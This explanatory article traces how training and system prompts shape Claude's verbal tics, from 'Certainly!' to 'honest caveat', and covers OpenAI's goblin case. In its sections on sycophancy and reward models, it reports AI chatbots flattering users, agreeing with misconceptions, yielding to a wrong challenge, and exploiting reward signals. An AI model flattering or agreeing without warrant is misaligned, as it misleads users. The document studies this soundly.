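# Claude's verbal tics, from "Certainly!" to "I aim to", and how preference training may produce them

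## What is a verbal tic in a language model?

A verbal tic in a language model is an expression that the model repeats with little regard to whether the context calls for it. If a user asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to put five surnames in alphabetical order and the answer begins with "Certainly!", the word does no harm. It becomes a tic when it also opens a bug fix, a summary of a contract and a letter of condolence. Users informally call phrases they recognise as typical of Claude "Claudeisms". In August 2024, Anthropic began to publish the standing instructions it gives the chatbot (Willison, 2024). Some of them list phrases for Claude to avoid, including "Certainly!" and "I aim to be direct" (Anthropic, *System prompts*).

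A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given any instructions, the user's request and the answer so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, or takes the most likely one, then adds it to the text and repeats the step. For the surnames, the first token might be "Certainly" with probability 0.4, "Here" with 0.3 and "Sure" with 0.1 (the numbers are invented). In these terms, a tic is a phrase whose probability stays high across requests that have little in common. A longer tic depends mostly on a high probability at its start, because few continuations are plausible after an opening like "I aim to be".

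The method of drawing tokens seems to matter little in practice, though it could in principle create a tic. Software that always took the most likely token would turn that 0.4 probability into the same opening for every such answer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) generated answers from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with four drawing methods and trained a classifier to tell the methods apart. It was right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of classifier told five companies' chat models apart with 97.1% accuracy. The habits therefore lie mainly in the token probabilities, which come from training.

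### Where a phrase can gain probability

Anthropic's *persona selection model* article describes the first stage of training as learning to predict what comes next, over vast amounts of data. This produces a base model, which continues documents and has no settled way of answering people. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later training stages, answered in two sentences and stopped.

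A base model can already produce polite openings, because people write them, but it has no particular tendency to use them after every request. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer one account of how that tendency arises. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A consistent character of this kind is called a persona, and "Claude" is one. If this account is right, a phrase could become more likely without anyone rewarding it, just because the selected character talks that way.

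The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the base model to reproduce, token by token, example answers written by people or other models. This is the most direct way for a phrase to become a habit. If a large share of the examples open with "Certainly!", each one makes the model more likely to open its own answers that way. SFT also passes habits from one model to another. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same base model, Qwen2.5 7B, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. A classifier could then tell the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. The RLHF Book's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* lists removing common phrases such as "Certainly" from training data among the ordinary tools for shaping a model's manner.

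To measure how tuning changes a model's word choice, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned model write answers and checked how highly the base model ranked each token. With Llama 2 7B and its chat version, across 1,000 examples, the base model ranked the same token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. Many of the remaining tokens, about one in thirteen, were stylistic, such as "Thank", the "Of" of "Of course" and the "Great" of "Great question". The models also differed most at the start of an answer, where "Certainly!" appears. Two of the three tuned models in the study had gone through SFT alone, and the shifted words were much the same, so preference training is not necessary for this sort of change.

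These models are old and small, and the stronger reading of the result, that tuning changes little except style, is disputed. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) cites work in which performance kept improving as developers added post-training data, which suggests that tuning changes more than style. The dispute matters less for tics, since both sides can accept that tuning changes the stylistic tokens.

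After SFT, developers collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same request, each pair labeled with the answer a judge preferred. The judge may be a person or an AI, and training on these comparisons is generally called preference training. Collecting the pairs doesn't change a model, but the resulting data can favor a phrase if it appears more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. This can happen even if the judge didn't like the phrase, perhaps because the answers that opened politely were also more complete.

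A reward model then learns from these pairs to give any answer a numerical score. In an early version of this method, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) built the reward model from the SFT model, with the last layer removed, so that it took a prompt and a response and produced a single number. Because a reward model has to generalise from the comparisons it has seen, it may give points for a surface feature that correlated with winning, even on requests where no judge ever saw that feature.

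The last stage is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the judges are people. The model writes complete answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. SFT adjusts the model token by token toward a given text, whereas reinforcement learning, as Lambert explains, uses a score for the whole response. An opening word is therefore reinforced or discouraged along with everything that follows it, and over many samples it becomes more likely if answers that contain it tend to score better than those that don't. The 2022 recipe also subtracted a penalty at each token for drifting from the SFT model. This discourages new oddities, but not phrases that the SFT model already favours.

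The words that reinforcement learning makes more common depend on the reward, and they need not be pleasantries. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies the method of Lin and colleagues to models trained on reasoning and mathematics problems. SFT shifted words related to content and presentation, while reinforcement learning shifted a very small set of words, most of them tied to calculation. In early chat models, where the reward stood in for human approval, Lambert counts "Certainly!" among the common signs of over-optimization, meaning that training kept raising the score after it had stopped tracking quality. Lambert considers it an open research question which error in the process produces such signs.

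One tic has been documented across several stages of training, though in OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers with the creatures over answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Mentions then rose outside that personality too, and OpenAI later found many of them in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. So what a model writes during reinforcement learning can become example text for training its successor.

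### What a system prompt can change

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before a conversation. It affects the model's output because each token's probability depends on the text before it, including the system prompt. An instruction to avoid "Certainly" lowers the word's probability while the instruction is there, but it does not change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training.

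The old probabilities return when the instruction is removed. The current version of Anthropic's *System prompts* says that updates to the prompts in Claude's own apps do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies build on the model. Two people using the same Claude model can therefore see the same tic at different rates.

### Definition and kinds

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on eight developers' models, gives the most careful definition so far. It defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or discourse pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". A phrase must recur, either across comparable contexts or within one long conversation, so a single irritating answer is not enough to establish a tic. The recurrence must also be only loosely connected to what the situation requires. The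 review sorts the patterns into seven categories and gives a question about context for each.

| Category | What recurs | What to ask about it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical preference | Favourite words, such as "delve" | Is the word commoner than in comparable writing, and does it mark a needed distinction? |
| Stock framing | Openings, summaries, invitations to continue | Does the frame help, or does it turn up whatever the task? |
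| Rhetorical template | Formulaic contrasts, inflated significance, fixed cadence | Does the structure advance the argument? |
| Praise and validation | Routine approval of a question, plan or story | Is the praise in proportion, and did the model assess the claim? |
| Canned empathy | The same reassurance for different troubles | Does it address the particulars? |
| Local repetition | Repeated clauses, passages or explanations | Does it teach or summarise, or only slow the reader? |
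| Excessive elaboration | Preambles, headings, caveats, restatements | How much relevant information repays the reading? |

"Certainly!" is clearly stock framing. "I aim to be direct" is harder to classify. It usually comes at the start, which makes it stock framing too, but in its instruction against the phrase, Anthropic refers to "unnecessary caveats", and caveats fall under excessive elaboration. No category in the taxonomy covers a model describing its own manner instead of answering, which is what makes the phrase unusual. Single words such as "genuinely" and "honestly", which Anthropic mentions in later prompts, are closest to lexical preferences.

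"You're absolutely right!" belongs with praise and validation, and it shows why the question about context is needed. According to *Claude says “You're absolutely right!” about everything*, a summary of a bug report on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, Claude told a user who had written only "Yes please." that they were absolutely right, although the message made no claim.

### Tics, sycophancy and mode collapse

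That reply was a tic, although it looks like flattery and discussions of Claude's habits often treat it that way. Sycophancy is agreement or praise that the facts do not support. The model endorsed nothing false when it replied to "Yes please.", but if the user had just proposed a faulty fix, the same three words would have been both a tic and sycophantic. Detecting sycophancy therefore requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted, which cannot be done by counting phrases.

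Sycophancy can also occur without a verbal tic. Wu and colleagues cite a May 2026 report that Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, changed its answer after a user wrongly challenged it. They treat giving way under pressure without new evidence as one sign of sycophancy, and a chatbot can do that without repeating any particular phrase. This happened in a single exchange, so it doesn't show how varied Doubao's answers are in general.

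Mode collapse is a loss of that variety, in which a model's outputs narrow toward a few typical answers when many would do. For example, a model might tell the same joke about a scarecrow every time someone asks for a joke. The joke isn't flattery and appears only when someone asks for one, so it is not a tic by the definition above. A reader would notice the problem only by comparing many answers to the same request. The narrowing may not involve a phrase. In one set of experiments that Wu and colleagues review, when language models rewrote people's prose, the variance in its complexity fell by 21 to 50%.

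In the opposite case, a model opens every reply with "Certainly!" but writes ten quite different poems for ten requests. The model isn't endorsing any claim by saying "Certainly!", so the tic is easy to distinguish from sycophancy. It is harder to distinguish from mode collapse, because the model has narrowed to one option for its first word. This could be called a small mode collapse if one looks only at the opening, but not if one looks at the whole answer.

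### Counting a tic

Useful expressions also recur, so frequency alone can't identify a tic. A manual repeats its technical terms, and a reassuring sentence may be what a worried person needs. For example, when OpenAI searched its training data for creatures related to the goblins, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Wu and colleagues therefore propose two measures. The incidence of a pattern is the number of responses that contain it at least once, divided by the number of eligible responses. The unwarranted incidence has the same denominator, but its numerator counts only responses where annotators judge at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate. If 300 of 1,000 answers contain "Certainly" and the annotators find it needless in 240 of them, the figures are 30% and 24%. The gap could be much larger for "You're absolutely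 right!" in a sample where the users were mostly right. The second measure takes more work because annotators must read each case and researchers must report how often the annotators agreed.

A fair count also needs a baseline of language with a similar purpose and audience. Researchers should compare chatbot replies with human replies to similar requests, because any courtesy would look excessive next to an encyclopedia. They should also correct for length, since a longer answer gives every phrase more chances to appear. They should record the exact model version and system prompt, and test a list of suspect phrases on text other than the text they drew it from.

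Comparing models with one another is easier than comparing them with people, but it doesn't show whether a model uses a phrase more than people do. Among the five chat models that Sun and colleagues studied, "certainly" was characteristic of ChatGPT, while "according to" and "based on" were characteristic of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet Anthropic specifically instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its system prompt, to avoid starting responses with "Certainly". Both can be true because the study counts a phrase as characteristic of a model if it helps to separate that model from the other four. A word that Claude overused and ChatGPT overused even more would therefore count as ChatGPT's. To settle whether "Certainly!" was a tic of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, researchers would need to compare the model's answers to ordinary requests, with and without the system prompt, with people's answers to the same requests.

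## Which phrases did Anthropic tell Claude to avoid, and did it work?

Since July 2024, Anthropic has told various Claude models to avoid polite openings such as "Certainly!", announcements such as "I aim to be direct", praise for the user's question, and words such as "genuinely" and "honestly". Anthropic's public archive of system prompts gives the wording and date of these instructions, but not how often Claude used the phrases before or after. The main clue to whether an instruction worked is therefore what Anthropic asked for next. Anthropic dropped "Certainly!" from the list within months, and it is absent from the later prompts in the table below, but phrases in which Claude vouches for its own honesty kept coming back in new forms.

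Claude models come in sizes called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest. In June 2026 Anthropic added Fable, which ranks above Opus.

| Date of prompt | Model | What it says about phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Avoid "Certainly!", "Of course!", "Absolutely!", "Great!", "Sure!" |
| 22 October 2024 | Upgraded 3.5 Sonnet, 3.5 Haiku | Avoid "I aim to", "I need to be honest" and variants; "Certainly!" no longer listed |
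| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No phrases listed |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Never open by praising a question, idea or observation |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No phrases listed |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Avoid "genuinely", "honestly", "straightforward" |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | No phrases listed |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | The February ban again, with a reason |
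| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | The same ban and reason, plus a remark on clichés |
| 30 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Also avoid "worth noting", "honest caveat" and several sentence patterns |

### Openings and announcements, 2024

In the July 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic asked for answers without "unnecessary affirmations or filler phrases" and gave five examples, including "Certainly!". It also told Claude not to start a response with "Certainly" "in any way", presumably because a model could obey a ban on "Certainly!" and still write "Certainly, here is the list". In the same prompt, Anthropic told Claude not to begin a refusal with "I'm sorry" or "I apologize".

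The prompts for Opus 3 and Haiku 3 from the same day have no such list. This is only weak evidence that those models lacked the habit, because their prompts contain almost no instructions about style, and the one for Haiku 3 is seven sentences long. Anthropic may have put more work into the prompt for its newest model.

In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet and replaced the old list with a new list of ten phrases, seven of which begin with "I aim to". One of them, "I aim to be direct while remaining thoughtful...", stops mid-sentence. The near-duplicates and the unfinished sentence suggest that someone copied the phrases from real answers, although Anthropic doesn't say where they came from. The list is strong evidence of the habit, since Anthropic would have had little reason to collect ten variants of something Claude rarely wrote.

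After the list, the prompt has a broader rule that Claude "NEVER starts with or adds caveats about its own purported directness or honesty". The rule applies whatever the wording, so "Let me be frank" would also break it. Anthropic also told Claude to avoid "rote words or phrases", so even after Anthropic dropped "Certainly!" from the list, Claude wasn't supposed to open every answer with it.

On the same day, Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Haiku to avoid the same ten phrases. Two models of different sizes are unlikely to have had the same ten habits, so Anthropic probably wrote the list for one model and reused it for the other. A ban in a model's prompt is therefore good evidence that some Claude model had the habit, but weaker evidence that this particular model did.

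Four months later, the prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet no longer included the "I aim to" clause or the general warning about rote phrases. The archive's dates are not always reliable, though. The October 2024 entry for 3.5 Haiku includes a second prompt, for conversations with images, which lacks the "I aim to" clause. But that prompt mentions 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, so Anthropic must have written or revised it after the entry's date.

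### Praise and agreement, 2025

In the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic addressed a different kind of opening. It told the model never to start by calling a question, idea or observation good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent or "any other positive adjective". The rule therefore also covers unlisted phrases such as "What a thoughtful question".

By 31 July 2025, Anthropic had added a much longer instruction telling Claude to evaluate theories and claims critically "rather than automatically agreeing or praising them", and to point out errors and missing evidence. This rule was aimed at sycophancy, while the May rule was aimed at a verbal tic. The August prompt for Opus 4.1 included both rules, but the September prompt for Sonnet 4.5 included neither.

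These rules don't clearly cover "You're absolutely right!", the phrase that users of Claude Code complained about, because praising a user for being correct isn't quite the same as praising a question or an idea. A closer match is the May prompt's instruction to think an issue through before accepting a user's correction, since users also make mistakes. That instruction wouldn't have helped with the user who wrote only "Yes please.", because that message contained no correction.

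The complaint doesn't show that Claude disobeyed a published instruction. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes the prompts for its consumer apps but not for Claude Code, so we can't tell from the archive whether Claude Code had a rule against flattery at the time.

### "Genuinely" and "honestly", 2026

For about four months, starting with the prompt for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic seems to have relied on general advice about tone in its new prompts. Then, in February 2026, it included one sentence in the prompt for Opus 4.6 telling Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", but didn't explain why. Anthropic used the same sentence for Sonnet 4.6 twelve days later.

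In April the sentence was missing from the prompt for Opus 4.7, along with the rule just before it, which told Claude not to write actions between asterisks, like stage directions. Both habits may have faded in the new model, or Anthropic may have been tidying that part of the prompt. The prompt for Fable 5 didn't ban the three words either, according to Anthropic's Russian-language page for it, *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026).

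The Fable 5 prompt did restrict some stock phrases, but for the sake of users' wellbeing. Anthropic told Claude never to thank people merely for reaching out, and to avoid repeating that it was willing to keep talking. In the same instructions, Anthropic explains that it does not want people to rely too heavily on Claude. The restrictions would also remove some of the canned empathy that readers find irritating, but Anthropic doesn't give that as a reason.

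The ban on the three words returned in July, in the first prompt on Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that reproduces the prompts in English. This time Anthropic explained that Claude is "honest by default" and that words that try to convince the reader of this "come off as disingenuous". This explains the words' effect on readers but not why Claude uses them so much. Giving a reason might still make the instruction more effective, since a model could apply it to "frankly", which isn't on the list.

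Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the Korean-language page for the next Fable model, has the same ban and explanation. It adds that every word should contribute something and that clichés typically don't.

On 30 October Anthropic gave Opus 5 a longer set of restrictions, telling it to write plainly and avoid "mannered devices". These include asides between dashes, contrasts of the form "not X, but Y", sentences that save their point for after a colon, and scare quotes around invented labels. The prompt also lists two stock phrases, "worth noting" and "honest caveat". The 9 November version keeps all of this. Anthropic had moved from listing words to describing sentence patterns, which are much harder to find with a simple search.

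### What a ban proves

Anthropic says that it updates the prompts periodically "to improve Claude's responses". Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, treats changes between versions as evidence of product decisions, and writes that prompts have to accommodate models and products that keep changing. On this reading, a phrase ban patches behaviour that someone noticed in a finished model. This is plausible, because editing a prompt is far quicker than retraining a model.

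An instruction to avoid a phrase suggests only that someone at Anthropic saw the phrase often enough, or disliked it enough, to write a sentence about it. It doesn't show whether the phrase appeared in 2% of answers or 40%, or whether Claude used it more than other chatbots did. Rivals' prompts are little help with that comparison, because few are public. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, calls Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products.

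The removal of a ban is harder to interpret. In each case in the table, Anthropic dropped the phrases from the list when it released a new model, so the instructions and the model's weights changed together. Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 out of saying "genuinely", which would have made the ban unnecessary. Or it may have found that the ban did little, or that it made the writing worse in some other way. The ban's return with Opus 5 is compatible with any of these explanations, because the habit could have faded and come back or been there all along.

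Some of Claude's repeated phrases came from Anthropic's prompts. The July 2024 prompt that banned "Certainly!" also told Claude to ask, after every block of code, whether the user would like an explanation. It told Claude to end answers about very obscure topics with a reminder that it might "hallucinate", and to use that word. Anthropic dropped the question about code in October 2024 and restored it for 3.7 Sonnet. A user who saw this question after every script might have taken it for a tic, but Claude was following an instruction, and the habit may have had nothing to do with training.

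### Did the instructions work?

The best evidence of success is for "Certainly!". Anthropic dropped the explicit ban for the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet, though it was clearly still willing to list phrases to avoid, so the new model probably no longer opened most answers that way. This doesn't show that the instruction worked on the old model. Anthropic may have filtered the word out of the new model's training data, though it has not said so in the archive.

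The evidence of failure is stronger for words about honesty. In July, Anthropic told Opus 5 not to say "honestly" and explained why in the prompt. Three months later it added "honest caveat" to the list. Claude uses both to vouch for its own honesty, and the July explanation already covered the new phrase, so Anthropic would have had little reason to add it if Claude had stopped doing this. Anthropic had also banned "I need to be honest", which serves the same purpose, in 2024.

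Anthropic may instead have written the new October paragraph for Opus 5.5, which was available by then, and copied it into the prompt for Opus 5, much as it seems to have reused the "I aim to" list in 2024. Even so, some Claude model had presumably been writing "honest caveat". The simplest explanation is that banning particular words can leave the underlying tendency in place, so the model expresses it in other words. The archive can't confirm this, because the successive models were also trained differently.

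The wording of the prompts may also push Claude slightly toward the style Anthropic wants it to avoid. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic asks Claude to show "genuine curiosity" a few paragraphs before banning "genuinely". The prompt with the instruction against asides between dashes contains several of them. Even a ban has to include the word it forbids. It is unclear whether any of this matters in practice, since a clear instruction may easily outweigh it.

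The October change offers a better comparison than the earlier ones because Anthropic revised the instructions for a model already in use. Someone with enough answers from Opus 5 in the app could count dashes and stock phrases before and after 30 October. The comparison would still be imperfect because, in the same revision, Anthropic added rules on children's medicine and on questions about politicians, and told Claude not to repeat users' messages back to them, all of which could affect its wording.

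The API would allow a cleaner test, because Anthropic's app prompts do not apply there. A researcher could send the same requests to Opus 5 twice, once with no system prompt and once with only the sentence about "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". If the three words became rarer, the instruction would have worked in a narrow sense. The researcher should also count substitutes such as "frankly", "to be honest" and "honest caveat", because an increase in those would mean that Opus 5 had kept the habit in different words. Sending the same requests to Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 without a system prompt would help explain the gap in the record. If Opus 4.7 used the three words much less than Opus 4.6 did, Anthropic probably dropped the ban because the new model no longer needed it.

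## How can preference training turn a phrase into a habit?

Preference training can make a phrase very common even if judges favour it only slightly, because a small difference in reward can greatly change how often the model uses it. A ban in a system prompt then works against token probabilities that training has already set.

### The reward formula

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of reinforcement learning as the average reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually the SFT model. The penalty is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the model moves away. The best possible trade-off has an exact solution:

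P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the request and y is a complete answer to it. P_old(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and P_new(y | x) is the probability after training. r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer. The developers choose β (beta), a positive number that sets how heavily training penalizes drift. exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities of all possible answers to x add up to 1.

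At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. So the reward minus β times the logarithm of P_new/P_old must be the same for every answer to a request, and rearranging that gives the formula. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the new probabilities, so only differences in reward matter. Since the formula multiplies the old probabilities, it amplifies phrases that the starting model already uses at least occasionally.

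Suppose a model opens 5% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the reward model scores any answer 0.2 higher with the opener than without it (these numbers are invented). At β = 0.1, the opener's weight is multiplied by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. It rises from 0.05 to 0.37, against 0.95 for all other answers, so the opener's share grows to about 28%. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 55 and the share is about 74%.

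A reward edge of 0.2 is small. In the model of preferences that Rafailov and colleagues use, it means that a judge picks the answer with the opener 55% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal. Judges might not notice such a preference, yet the trained model could end up using the opener in three out of four answers.

For the opener to become a tic, the reward model also has to give it much the same small bonus on every request. Suppose it instead added 0.2 for "Certainly!" before a list and subtracted 0.2 before a letter of condolence. At β = 0.1, the share of condolence letters that begin with "Certainly!" would fall from 5% to 0.7%, and the model would have learned to use the opener selectively.

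The example shows how the mechanism works but can't predict any model's behaviour, because real training only approaches this optimum and reward models score on different scales. Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to develop direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### Do people have such preferences?

The early evidence concerned agreement rather than phrases. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They used these comparisons to fit a statistical model that predicted which answer people had chosen. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points,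 roughly the size of the invented edge above. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also helped.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher still. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began.

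Later work makes the preference look weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), graded how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human preference data, including Anthropic's. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, with the rest tied. The gap was 8.6 points in the second dataset and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding agreement for good reasons may still teach a model to favor agreement in general. So "You're absolutely right!" could become a habit even if most of the users in the data were right.

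A preference for a behaviour in the data doesn't guarantee that the trained model will show more of it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, using three benchmarks. The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and most of the sycophancy was already present after SFT. Preference training can even weaken a verbal habit. According to *The One-Word Census* (2026), the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B was asked to pick a word 199 times and never answered "serendipity". The habit appeared with SFT, then fell to 7% of answers after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

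Juzek and Ward (2025) ran the most direct test for individual words in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had the base and tuned ("Instruct") versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, each from its midpoint. The tuned model used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4.

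Juzek and Ward then imitated how companies collect preference data. They had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts, and chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained many of its favourite words and the other contained few. They excluded notorious words such as "delve", which raters might have recognised. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 ratings after removing careless ones. The raters chose the version with more of the favourite words 52.4% of the time.

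In the formula, 52.4% corresponds to a reward edge of about 0.1. That would raise the invented opener from 5% to about 12% at β = 0.1, and to about 26% at β = 0.05. So even this preference would matter, if it is real.

The evidence that raters prefer the version with more favourite words is fairly thin. Juzek and Ward's main significance test treats the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. The figures from another analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only one and a half standard errors from an even split. In pairs where the version with more favourite words contained "nuanced", the word with the steepest rise, raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because the word stood out.

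The comparison of the two Llama models has a different weakness, because the tuned model had gone through both SFT and DPO. Juzek and Ward say that instruction tuning is not known to cause overuse of words. But Lin and colleagues found similar stylistic shifts in models that had gone through SFT alone.

### How reward models exaggerate

Reward models can turn a weak human preference into a stronger one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For 100 questions per feature, they used a language model to write two versions of an answer that differed mainly in that feature. They compared the scores of four reward models with the majority vote of three people. One sycophantic version begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", which is very close to the phrase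 that irritated Claude Code users.

The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs, and in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, the amount of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36). The training data partly explains this difference. In a sample of that data, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none, and the reward models may have exaggerated this small imbalance.

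For sycophancy, by contrast, the reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did. Three chatbots that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. AI judges may therefore favour a flattering phrase more than human judges do. Anthropic did use AI judgements for Claude 2, but according to Sharma and colleagues those concerned harmlessness, where flattery might have mattered less.

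Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and retrained the reward model to keep preferring the other one. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often the models and people chose the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had already been choosing the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, and retraining made them choose it even less. So a developer who penalises every surface feature may overcorrect some.

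A stock opening can change a reward by itself. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on pairs of answers that differed only in whether they began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five favoured the version without the hedge, even when the answer was wrong. When only the correct answer had the hedge, their accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average. If Claude was trained with similar reward models, they could have favoured openings that sound direct, though nobody has tested "I aim to be direct" this way.

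Fein and colleagues also found that reward models are sensitive to the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they calculated how much more probable it was under a given language model than under a panel of others, then correlated the result with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Some were negative, so reward models give higher scores to certain language models' styles and lower scores to others.

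This suggests that a reward model trained on answers full of one model's habits may reward the same habits in the next model, so a tic could persist. Fein and colleagues think it plausible that this extends to Claude's style, but they couldn't test it because the method needs access to a model's token probabilities.

### The goblin investigation

None of these studies traces a phrase from a reward to a finished product. OpenAI did this in its goblin investigation, which began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

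The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

The prompt explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the answers with those words in 76.2% of datasets, as mentioned earlier. That figure doesn't show how much higher the reward was for those answers, but by the formula, a small difference could have been enough.

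OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without that prompt. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

Reusing model answers as SFT data then created a loop in which each generation could amplify the habit. In the invented example, if a successor started with the opener at 28%, another round with the same reward and β = 0.1 would raise it to 74%. Mentions of goblins became more common again in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never released with the Nerdy personality.

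OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data that contained the words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI used an instruction in Codex instead, much as Anthropic did with "Certainly!". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction tells the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

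OpenAI's post omits details that would help readers judge its explanation. It gives no absolute rates, so a 175% rise could mean going from 4 mentions of goblins per million responses to 11, or from 4 per thousand to 11. It doesn't give the size of the reward advantage or the strength of any drift penalty. It also doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the mentions disappeared. The case is still much stronger than a guess based on the finished model's behaviour, because OpenAI could inspect the reward itself.

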